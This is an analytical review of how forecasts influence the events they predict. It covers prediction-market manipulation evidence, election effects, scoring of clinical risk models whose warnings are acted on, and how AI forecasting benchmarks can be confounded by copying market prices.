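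If no experiment is acceptable, analysts must rely on ordinary records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, the 2022 paper that showed why fixed formulas cause trouble, examines when this can work. The basic method is to predict the outcome from both the original inputs and the system's prediction. If the prediction still helps once the inputs are known, that may be evidence that it influenced the outcome.

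This approach requires a record of everything that affected both the prediction and the outcome. Such a record is easier to keep for an automated system than for a human expert. A doctor may react to a patient's appearance without writing it down, but a model can use only the inputs it receives. If the operator has stored all of those inputs, a hidden factor can have affected the prediction only through them.

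The records must also contain different predictions for cases with the same inputs, unless the analyst makes further assumptions. Past randomisation provides such cases, as it did at ZOZOTOWN, and a model update can too. If a video site changes its model in June, similar clips may receive different scores in May and July. The analyst can compare how often people clicked on them, but has to assume that nothing else relevant changed between those months.

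Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff can mislead if something else changes at the same point. Suppose a site labels clips "recommended" if their predicted click rate is above 5 percent, and viewers click on clips just below the cutoff 5 percent of the time and on clips just above it 7 percent of the time. The label probably adds about 2 percentage points, unless the site also moves labelled clips to the top of the page.

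Monitoring a model's accuracy after launch is less reliable than random assignment. Gower-Winter and Krempl tested an earlier technique that checks whether the proportion of positive cases a model correctly identifies changes after launch. In their simulations, a prediction could change the outcome only if it was wrong. The technique detected influence less consistently than their own random-assignment test, even though it used whole datasets and their test used only a tenth of each. It did worst with accurate models, which make few wrong predictions and so have little influence to detect. The researchers rebuilt the technique from a written description, so the original might perform better, but it could still mistake outside changes for the model's influence.

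## Prediction markets and the events they forecast

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and a contract's price serves as a public forecast. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) puts combined trading on two such markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, at about $24 billion in April 2026, up from under $5 billion in September 2025.

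A market can influence the events it forecasts in three ways. Voters, donors or journalists may respond to the price. Traders may change the event, or the official record of it, so that their contracts pay. The price may also move other markets. No operator chooses the price, so nobody can randomise it the way a website can randomise its rankings. The evidence comes instead from experiments on voters, changes in contract rules and price moves that were largely unrelated to the event.

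### From price to probability

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if a candidate wins. A trader who puts the candidate's chance at 70 percent expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and one who puts it at 50 percent expects to gain 10 cents by selling. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and people read 60 cents as a 60 percent chance.

That reading is only approximate, partly because traders with more money have more effect on the price. Clinton and Huang, cited in *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026), studied the 2024 US presidential election and found that on 62 of the 65 days before the vote, the prices of the Trump and Harris contracts on at least one major platform did not add up to $1.

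If the price influences the event, traders have a reason to push it towards the self-consistent forecast. In the earlier example, where R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, a contract priced at 20 cents is worth 32 cents, so traders who know the function will keep buying until the price reaches 50 cents.

AI agents now trade in these markets, but it is hard to tell how much of the trading they do. Polymarket's public records identify wallets (accounts) but don't show whether a person, a simple program or a language model controls them. *Prediction Markets*, an online guide to the research, summarises two tests from spring 2026, both of which predate the best current models. In Prediction Arena, AI models traded real money for 57 days and lost 16 to 31 percent on Kalshi but only about 1 percent on Polymarket. In PolyBench, only two of seven models made money in simulated trading on Polymarket.

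Prediction markets can also influence AI systems. Nechepurenko writes that some AI trading systems routinely use prediction-market prices as inputs, which means many of them could react to the same price at once. Nechepurenko describes the paper's strongest claims about AI as speculative.

### Bandwagons and complacency

*When Predictions Become News*, an essay about news channels that report market prices, describes two ways a prediction market's price could affect an election. In a bandwagon, voters move towards the candidate who seems to be winning, which raises that candidate's price and attracts more voters. With complacency, the favourite's supporters stay at home because victory looks safe. Traders who expected complacency would keep the favourite's price closer to 50 cents.

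The case for complacency rests on a simple model of why people vote. A person votes if

P × B + D > C

where P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, D is the sense of civic duty and C is the cost of voting. News that one candidate is almost certain to win lowers P.

Forecasts that give a chance of winning can make a race look more one-sided than forecasts of vote shares do. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52 percent of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of winning is about 84 percent. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested both formats in *Projecting Confidence*. In a survey experiment with 4,151 Americans, those who saw a chance of winning were more certain that the leader would win than those who saw a vote share. About one in ten confused the chance of winning with the vote share.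 In a separate game that simulated elections, people voted less as the stated chance moved away from 50 percent. Vote-share forecasts had no similar detectable effect.

These experiments show that a forecast can change a decision to vote, but they used a game, which leaves out much of the duty and habit that lead people to vote in real elections. Westwood and colleagues also found in national election surveys that people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5 percent less likely to vote. Other differences between the two groups could explain some of this correlation.

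Even if confidence caused the whole difference, it would rarely change who won. If 2.5 percent of the leader's supporters stayed at home and everyone on the other side voted, a lead of 52 to 48 percent would shrink to about 51.4 to 48.6, and only leads under about 1.3 points would disappear. A forecaster who knew a race was that close would not give the leader a 90 percent chance, so the risk is greatest when a forecast is overconfident. Westwood and colleagues argue that this happened in 2016, when many forecasters gave Hillary Clinton more than a 90 percent chance because they underestimated the errors in polls.

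### Field experiments and real elections

Experiments in real elections have mostly found that telling voters a race is close has little effect on turnout. *When Predictions Become News* describes a Massachusetts legislative race that ended in a tie and was rerun. Enos and Fowler told randomly chosen voters about the tie, and turnout barely changed. In larger experiments by Gerber and colleagues, poll results changed people's beliefs about how close a race was but had little effect on whether they voted. In Swiss referendums, however, widely publicised close polls seem to have raised turnout by a few percentage points.

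Some of these results may understate the effect. Westwood and colleagues point out that messages about a close race had more effect by telephone than by postcard, and researchers can't check whether anyone read a postcard. They also cite a natural experiment in French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. But exit polls nearly reveal the result, so a market price weeks before an election would probably have much less effect.

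Evidence for bandwagons is mixed too. In a 2011 survey experiment, researchers gave 234 Americans randomly chosen figures for public support of three policies. Raising the figure from 20 to 80 percent increased a person's own support by about 8 percentage points on average. The effect was statistically significant only for free trade, on which opinions were weaker and did not follow party lines. In another experiment, reported on the London School of Economics blog EUROPP, seeing polls did not create feedback loops in opinion, although there were signs of a bandwagon on vaccination. Presidential candidates are much better known than trade agreements, so their supporters are probably harder to move.

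None of these experiments showed people a prediction-market price. A price might be more persuasive than a poll because people have bet money on it, but that is a guess. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback between such markets and elections as "empirically unresolved".

### When a price might coordinate behaviour

Nechepurenko accepts that effects on voters are mixed and often overstated, and looks instead at donors, party leaders and journalists, who each care about what the others will do. A donor who privately doubts a candidate may keep giving until there is a public sign, such as a falling price, that other donors have doubts too.

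According to the paper, a price is most likely to coordinate behaviour when:

- it is public and easy to understand
- the price move lasts
- the people watching it are uncertain and need to anticipate one another
- they consider the market credible
- no rival signal, such as a poll, points somewhere else.

Nechepurenko combines some of these conditions into a Signal Credibility Index:

index = VR × (1 − TS) × (1 − HHI)

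VR is a variance ratio, which is above 1 when price moves tend to continue and below 1 when they tend to reverse. TS is close to 1 when buying and selling are balanced and close to 0 when nearly everyone trades in the same direction. HHI measures concentration and equals 1 if a single trader holds everything. With VR at 1.2, TS at 0.3 and HHI at 0.2, the index is 1.2 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.67.

The paper applies the index to the price of Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory after three events in 2024:

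| Event | First price move | Move after four hours | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Trump debate | +11.1 cents | +2.0 cents | 0.15 |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump | +10.9 cents | +10.9 cents | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 cents | −2.0 cents | 0.22 |

By this measure, only the move after the assassination attempt was likely to coordinate anyone. But the index values rest partly on qualitative estimates, and the paper sets no threshold above which a price should matter. It also does not measure whether donors or journalists behaved differently after the three events. The paper claims elites respond much more strongly than voters, but the experiments it cites, on public opinion and online voting, did not measure the behavior of donors or journalists.

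The index may also miss Biden's withdrawal, the case that best fits the theory. The market's estimate of the chance that he would withdraw rose from about 19 percent before the debate to about 50 percent by the next day. Donors and party leaders were worrying about whether he would withdraw, but the paper calculates the index from the Trump contract, whose price soon fell back. Even with a better index, the debate would remain an obvious common cause of the price changes and the donors' actions, because donors watched it too.

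Another weakness is that the index treats one-sided trading as a sign of consensus. One person buying heavily through many wallets could produce a high score, because the trading would be one-sided but would not look concentrated.

### The cost of moving a price

If a price can coordinate behaviour, someone may try to move it for political reasons. Before Berlin's 1999 state election, the local headquarters of Germany's Free Democratic Party emailed members asking them to buy the party's contracts. The party argued in the email, which *When Predictions Become News* quotes, that many citizens mistook the prices for poll results. In October 2012, a large order on InTrade raised Mitt Romney's price from about 41 to 49 cents. The price soon fell back, and the media barely noticed.

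The cost of moving a market's price depends on how much other people are trading. In December, a buyer would have needed a little over $30,000 to move JD Vance's price on Kalshi from 30 to 33 cents in the market for the 2028 presidential election. Prices in smaller races are much cheaper to move. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined markets on the 2026 congressional midterms up to 10 August. On Polymarket, 87 percent of them had less than $10,000 in trades, and in 69 percent of those with current orders, $100 was enough to move the price by at least 5 cents.

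Trading volume can make a market look harder to move than it is. Beyoud (2025) reported a Columbia University estimate that wash trading, in which users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts, made up an average of 25 percent of Polymarket's trading over three years.

In simulations by Smart and colleagues, a large trader with mistaken beliefs moved the price roughly in proportion to that trader's share of the money in the market. The distortion lasted longer when other traders copied the price or were slow to learn. The market had no effect on the simulated election, so the model can show how a false price persists but not whether it would change how people vote.

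The midterm campaign also tested how prediction markets respond to false information. In August 2026, a 21-year-old man published invented polls on races in Los Angeles, Wisconsin and Nevada, and several news organisations reported them as real. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* quotes a Kalshi spokesman saying the markets "barely reacted at all". Kalshi also said that a trader who put more than $1 million on a candidate for Los Angeles mayor moved the odds for only nine seconds. Both claims come from a company with an interest in the answer, and both concern whether prices resist bad information. The midterm evidence predates election day and does not show whether prices changed anyone's vote.

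### Changing the event or the record

A trader who can affect the outcome can profit from doing so even if nobody else looks at the price. The payout creates the incentive to influence the outcome, so hiding the price would not remove it.

A prediction market sometimes changes the event it forecasts. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Prediction Markets Are Shaping Real-World Events and Eroding Public Trust* (2026) describes an October 2025 earnings call in which Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, mentioned a market where people bet on the words he would say, then read out a list of those words. Traders who had bet that he would say them won because the market existed.

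In other cases the target is the record that decides who gets paid. One Polymarket contract asked when Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad, and relied on a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank. Shortly before the contract settled, a staff member allegedly altered the map to show that Russia had taken the city, despite extensive evidence that it had not. Traders had bet more than $1.3 million. In France, a trader turned $119 into $21,398, and the authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with weather sensors, though an unlikely win does not prove tampering. Emanuel Fabian, a journalist, said that Polymarket users had threatened him to make him change a report on a missile attack, but he refused to change it.

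If the allegation about the map is true, the contract resolved as if the city had fallen when it had not. Anyone who scored forecasts against the market's official result would then have marked a correct forecast as wrong.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

The strongest evidence that traders change outcomes comes from contracts on the price of Bitcoin that Polymarket launched on 12 February 2026. A new contract opens every five minutes and pays $1 if the price five minutes later is at or above the starting price. Until August, Polymarket settled each contract on a single reading of a price that the data service Chainlink compiles from many exchanges.

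This gives traders a reason to push the price. Suppose Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left, and a trader has bought 10,000 contracts on a rise at 5 cents each, for $500. The trader buys Bitcoin heavily to lift the price, then sells it at a loss of $2,000. If the push works, the contracts pay $10,000, so the trader breaks even if it works a quarter of the time.

Dai and colleagues studied trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch. In the last ten seconds of each five-minute period, the gap between buying and selling grew by 50 percent relative to the rest of the period. This increase was about four times as large when the contract was still close to 50 cents, where a push could most easily decide the result.

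On average, the price then reversed about a tenth of its move from the last ten seconds over the next ten, rising to a quarter when the contract had been close to 50 cents. This reversal did not occur before the launch. As with shares, a reversal points to temporary trading pressure rather than news.

To estimate the money involved, the researchers selected the 10 percent of periods in which trading at the end was most lopsided compared with the rest of the period. In these 1,613 periods, sides that the market had given at least a 90 percent chance of winning lost 34 percent of the time when late trading went against them. In ordinary periods, such favourites lost 1 percent of the time. During the lopsided periods, 821 of about 243,000 wallets made a total of $8.2 million, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost $0.6 million.

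Real news in the final seconds would also produce lopsided trading and upset a favourite, so not every upset was the result of a push. The researchers chose the 821 wallets partly because each had made at least $2,000 in those periods, so the group was bound to show a profit, and some of its members will simply have been lucky.

Hedging is another possible explanation. A firm that has sold contracts that pay out if Bitcoin rises can protect itself by buying Bitcoin, then selling it once the contracts settle, which could also cause a reversal. Dai and colleagues reply that market makers built up their positions throughout the five minutes, but the Bitcoin trades came in a burst at the end. They also note that a firm has almost nothing to hedge when the result is nearly certain, yet late trading overturned many such results. Whether the trades were hedges matters for deciding if anyone broke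 the rules, but it matters less for measuring influence, because in either case the contract changed the price it was supposed to forecast.

### What the contract's length and rules reveal

Polymarket already had a fifteen-minute version, launched in October 2025, that settled in the same way. When it settled, lopsided trading in the last ten seconds rose by only 7 percent, with no detectable effect on the size of price moves and no reversal.

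This comparison is strong evidence because most rival explanations don't depend on a contract's length. News about Bitcoin does not arrive more often at the end of five-minute contracts. Traders may be busier at quarter past the hour, but the researchers allowed for that by measuring how those moments differed from other five-minute marks before either contract existed. But if traders are pushing the price, length should matter. The price typically moves about 1.7 (√3) times as far in fifteen minutes as in five, so it is less often close enough to its starting point for a push to decide the result. Assuming that Bitcoin's moves are of typical size and follow a bell curve, a push of 0.02 percent would change the result about 8 percent of the time after five minutes and 5 percent of the time after fifteen.

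That drop is smaller than the fall from 50 to 7 percent in late trading. Pushing costs money, so even a modest drop in the chance of success could make most attempts unprofitable. But the fifteen-minute figures come from an earlier period, when fewer traders may have known the method.

A change to the five-minute contract itself avoids that problem. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and from 14 August that average covered the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price during the last ten seconds therefore has only a sixth of its former effect on the result.

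| | 15-minute contract, Oct 2025–Feb 2026 | 5-minute contract, Feb–Apr 2026 | 5-minute contract, May–Aug 2026 | 5-minute contract with average price, Aug–Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in lopsided trading in the last ten seconds | 7% | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Rise in the size of price moves | None detected | 15% | 7% | None detected |
| Extra reversal when the result was undecided | None detected | 15% of the move | 18% of the move | None detected |
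| Losses by 90% favourites when late trading went against them | – | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |

The asset and the length of the contract stayed the same, and only the reward for a late push changed. A common driver such as news would have kept moving Bitcoin in the last ten seconds. Hedging is harder to rule out, because the new rule also makes the contract less sensitive to the final price, which reduces the need for a late hedge. Publicity may also have contributed, since Bloomberg reported the study's first version on 15 July, three weeks before the change. If it scared traders off, late trading should have started to fall in July.

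The researchers also followed 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million during lopsided periods in the 79 days before the change. In the 79 days after it, these wallets made $8,000. Some decline was likely anyway, because some of these winners had been lucky. Choosing wallets in spring and counting their profits in early summer, when the old rule still applied, would show how large that decline normally is.

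### Polymarket odds and Trump Media shares

Prediction-market prices can also move other markets. Flynn and Tarkom, in *How Do Financial Markets Price Political Uncertainty?*, compared Trump's daily odds on Polymarket in 2024 with the share returns of Trump Media, which runs his social network, Truth Social. According to the summary in *Prediction Markets*, they used Granger tests, among other methods, and found that the returns lagged the odds by three to five days.

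Investors may have bought the shares because the odds had risen. But news that improved Trump's chances, such as a good poll, could have raised both the odds and the expected value of his company. The share price would then lag the odds in the same way if Polymarket's odds adjusted to the news faster than the share price did.

Trading hours could explain some of the lag. Polymarket is always open, while the stock market closes at weekends. The attempt to assassinate Trump and Biden's withdrawal both happened at weekends, so the odds could change immediately but the share price couldn't change until Monday. Trading hours can't easily explain a lag of three to five days, though. So long a lag is also surprising in a heavily traded share, because competition between traders should shorten it.

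If news drives both Polymarket's odds on Trump and Trump Media's share price, the link between them should weaken once researchers account for polls and major events, and other platforms' odds should predict the share price about as well as Polymarket's do. If investors follow Polymarket itself, the shares should also respond when its odds move without public news. In autumn 2024, a French trader pushed up Trump's odds by betting tens of millions of dollars on him. Public news would not explain a rise in Trump Media's shares after those bets, but the trader had commissioned private polls, so his bets may have anticipated information that reached other investors later. A rise on the day people noticed the higher odds would suggest that the odds influenced investors, while a rise only after similar public polls appeared would suggest that the bets anticipated the news.

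Nechepurenko considers financial markets the clearest case of prices that shape behaviour, citing the market-implied odds of a US interest-rate cut. In April 2024, the odds of a June cut fell from about 50 percent to 19.4 percent in a day, and traders adjusted their positions. But the fall followed an unexpectedly high inflation figure, which would have led traders to adjust even if nobody had published the odds.

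A forecasting error provides a better test. On the night of the 2018 midterms, the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave Republicans a 60 percent chance of keeping the House of Representatives because its model extrapolated wrongly from partial results. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' price on the prediction market PredictIt rose above 50 cents, and that yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Financial experts thought the rise in yields was unlikely to be chance, because little else was happening and the only open market was in London, where it was 1 a.m.

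The forecast was wrong, so the price moves did not come from good foresight. The forecast and the price could still have had a common cause, because traders were watching the same partial results and may have made the same mistake as the model. Minute-by-minute prices could help show whether this happened or whether traders were following the forecast. If PredictIt's price moved only after the website's forecast did, and fell back as soon as the website corrected its model, traders were probably following the forecast. If the price moved first, it is more likely that the early votes misled them.

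## Scoring forecasters whose forecasts are acted on

Researchers usually score forecasters by comparing their predictions with what happened. When people act on a forecast, it affects the outcome and therefore its own score. As with the hospital forecasts of death and readmission, a useful warning can look inaccurate, and a harmful prediction can look accurate.

### A warning that spoils its own score

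The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, with the result coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is p and the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster that can't affect q gets the best expected score by stating what it actually believes.

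Suppose system A forecasts a 60 percent risk of septic shock for a hospital patient, which is correct if nobody acts. Doctors see the warning, treat the patient early and cut the risk to 20 percent. System B forecasts a 20 percent risk for the same patient.

| | Expected score if nobody acts | Expected score after doctors act on A's warning |
|---|---|---|
| System A (60%) | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| System B (20%) | 0.40 | 0.16 |

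System A is the better forecaster, but B ranks first when both are scored on results after treatment, because A's warning led to treatment that lowered the risk. If the hospital replaced A with B because of this ranking, no warning would go out, the risk would return to 60 percent, and B's expected score would worsen to 0.40.

Retraining A on the new outcomes would cause the same problem, because A would learn to predict 20 percent and doctors would stop treating. If doctors treat whenever the forecast is above one half, no forecast is correct, as in the earlier example of social distancing.

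Influence also changes what the score seems to reveal about a system's weaknesses. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts:

score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. Calibration error is the gap between stated probabilities and actual rates, and resolution is how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Suppose forecaster A correctly gives half of the patients a 60 percent risk and the other half 20 percent, and doctors treat everyone in the high-risk half.

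| | Nobody acts | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.08 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.24 |

After the warnings, both halves have a 20 percent risk. A now seems unable to tell patients apart, even though its ability to do so let doctors treat the right ones.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe this problem for models that predict dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. They warn that the models whose predictions lead to the most successful treatment may have the lowest measured accuracy, and that clinicians may stop using them as a result.

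They also give an example of the opposite case, in which a model predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for a patient with lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients with at least a 10 percent chance, so the patient goes without one and dies. If 9 percent of such patients would survive with the machine and none without it, withholding the machine would improve the model's expected Brier score from 0.082 to 0.008. Retraining would then lower the prediction to zero, and the data would no longer contain survivors to contradict it.

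### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals often check a model after launch by measuring its AUC (area under the curve). For a model that predicts survival, this is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

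In one example, a cancer centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to give it only to those likely to live longest. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour grows, and the centre stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

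Suppose there are 100 patients of each type:

| | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model leads to 20 extra deaths, and its AUC rises because those deaths widen the gap between the two groups. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, a harmful model's AUC could rise by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not unusually strong.

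A higher AUC can also be good news. If the centre had previously treated nobody, and began treating only patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUC would rise if the treatment helped them. The meaning of a change therefore depends on who got treatment before and who gets it now:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
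| Everyone | Only patients with a good predicted outcome | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one | Only patients with a good predicted outcome | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table works because only one group's treatment changes in each case, so any change in the AUC must come from that group. It assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, that the hospital previously treated everyone alike, and that the mix of patients stays the same. A new drug or a change in nursing could also change the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look for harm afterwards, not as a substitute for a trial.

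Checking calibration would have exposed the change at the cancer centre, because the model predicted that 50 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30 percent did. But the sepsis model's calibration also worsened, even though patients were better off. Poor calibration after launch can show that something has changed, but not whether the change was good.

If a model is calibrated both before and after launch, using it to choose treatments has not changed the rate of the outcome in any group. Calibration before launch means that the model's prediction for each group equals the old rate, and calibration after launch means that the same prediction equals the new rate, so the two rates must be the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. They also point out that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring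 medical AI focus mainly on predictive performance.

### What each kind of test measures

The risk of mistaking influence for foresight depends on how researchers collect the forecasts.

| Test | Can the forecast affect the outcome? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest on past events | No | The system may have seen the answers |
| Live forecast, sealed until the outcome | No | Results take time, and nobody can use the forecast |
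| Published live forecast | Yes | The score mixes anticipation with influence |
| Live trading | Yes | Profit also depends on timing and the size of bets |

A backtest excludes only the influence of the system under test. If a hospital was already using another risk model when it collected its records, the recorded outcomes still reflect that model's influence. A sealed forecast can likewise be right because it anticipates how people will react to someone else's published forecast.

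Leaked answers can decide a close backtest. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system as indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records. According to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions whose answers were already known, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast. Its developers estimated that 1.65 percent of its search results leaked later information. If leaks gave away the answers to 3 percent of the questions, they would account for the whole difference. The developers also tested the system on 64 live markets, too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

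*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models to predict events in a simulated world, where no answers exist online and nobody acts on the forecasts. However, skill in a simulation may not carry over to real events. Across 30 models, the correlation between *ForecastBench-Sim* rankings and those of ForecastBench, which uses real events, was only 0.43.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how each of 288 ideas would change a machine-learning program's score, and tested every idea in a real experiment regardless of the predictions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82 percent of the ideas. A laboratory that ran only the ideas its model favoured couldn't measure accuracy this way, because it would never learn which rejected ideas would have worked.

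### ForecastBench and the price in the question

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, a test that issues 500 yes-or-no questions about future events every two weeks. Half the questions, such as whether riots in the Philippines will increase, come from databases, and half come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket. A forecast submitted to this test is unlikely to affect those riots, so the score mostly measures anticipation.

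The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) is the latest published comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for differences in question difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

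In a more recent contest, people and AI systems answered the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had led by 20 points. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

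Equal scores don't show that an AI system worked out its forecasts independently. ForecastBench's main competition gives entrants the market price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices and that it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has established how far the top systems do the same. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer.

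Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much a forecaster could gain by copying. ForecastBench's scoring has two steps, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty
index = 100 × (1 − √average adjusted score)

For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. On 11 August 2026, the index on market questions was as follows:

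| Forecaster | Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Always answering 50 percent would give an index of about 50, so the test models had almost no success without the price. When they had the price, they would have done better by copying it. Much of their score therefore measures how well the traders who set the price anticipated events.

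Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entrants because it uses the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price given in the question. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Others had singled them out before this analysis, so their results are more credible than if Dominus had picked the best two of 527.

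A change in the published index doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy has changed, either. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts dated from 2024. The average difficulty had risen as newer questions entered the pool.

### Sealed forecasts and real money

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a test that keeps forecasts secret until a deadline without requiring anyone to trust the organiser. Each AI agent combines its forecasts on a set of Polymarket questions with a secret number, converts the result into a code called a hash, and publishes the hash before the deadline. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the hash, but changing them later would produce a different hash. After the deadline, the agent reveals its forecasts and the secret number so that anyone can check that they match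 the hash.

The agents don't trade. Their main score, Alpha, is the market price's Brier score minus the agent's. If the price is 60 cents, the agent forecasts 80 percent, and the event happens, Alpha is 0.16 − 0.04, or 0.12. An agent that copies the price always gets zero.

This design stops agents from copying one another, but their forecasts could still influence the event. Agents reveal them after the deadline, which can be well before the event, so people could act on them. Keeping the forecasts secret until the outcome is known would prevent this. The organisers would then have to give unrevealed forecasts a very bad score, because agents would otherwise reveal only the successful ones.

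Small differences in skill also take many forecasts to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an average Alpha of 0.02 requires about 350 forecasts for an 80 percent chance of detection, and an Alpha of 0.01 about four times as many. A forecast's modest influence on the event can change its score by just as much. If an event would have a 60 percent chance of happening, but publishing that forecast lowers the chance to 50 percent, the forecast's expected Brier score worsens by 0.02. The paper's abstract describes its results as simulated, with live ones to follow, although other passages describe a live evaluation.

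In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models traded real money from 12 January to 9 March 2026. They lost money on Kalshi and almost broke even on Polymarket. These results measure trading profit, not just forecast accuracy, since a model can estimate probabilities well and still lose money by betting too much or at the wrong time. Four newer models made simulated trades, and the best of them gained 6 percent on Polymarket, but their trial lasted only three days, which is too short to separate skill from luck.

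The paper describes results from real exchanges as ground truth that "cannot be gamed or overfitted", but the five-minute Bitcoin contracts show that traders can affect an outcome to win a bet. Traders can also profit without changing the event. If an AI agent buys a contract at 40 cents and others copy it, raising the price to 50 cents, the agent can sell at a profit before anyone knows the result. Reporting profits from contracts sold early separately from profits on those held until the event would show how much depended on other traders' reactions, although a price can also rise because of real news.

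### When AI agents help set the price

A market price is a useful benchmark because it combines many people's knowledge. As AI agents trade more, prices increasingly reflect their forecasts too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that one founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that another said his was beating both Kalshi and Polymarket. Systems this successful would help set prices.

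Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening and the market price is 60 cents. An agent that forecasts 70 percent has an expected Alpha of 0.01. If similar agents then buy until the price reaches 70 cents, the expected Alpha falls to zero, although the agent's forecast is as good as before. A low Alpha can therefore mean either that an agent has no skill or that the market price already reflects its forecasts.

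Alpha can also hide shared mistakes. If the true chance is 50 percent but the agents all think it is 70, they will push the price to 70 cents and again have an Alpha of zero. The ordinary Brier score would reveal the mistake over many such events, unless the price affected the outcomes. If a price of 70 cents raised the chance to 70 percent, the agents would look perfectly calibrated.

Adding more agents doesn't help much if their errors are similar. By the earlier formula for the average of correlated errors, averaging 274 forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 is about as accurate as averaging three independent ones. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals and did much worse than the team of the best ten. This may be partly because the larger team included many weak bots, so we can't tell from the result how similar the bots'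 errors were.

AI traders can also fail to combine what they know. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran 1,772 small markets in which three AI agents together had enough information to answer a yes-or-no question with certainty, but each had only part of it. In the two easiest settings, the typical final price implied a chance close to 100 percent for the correct answer. That chance fell to 73 percent in a harder setting and 50 percent in the hardest, where agents had to work out what others believed about one another's information.

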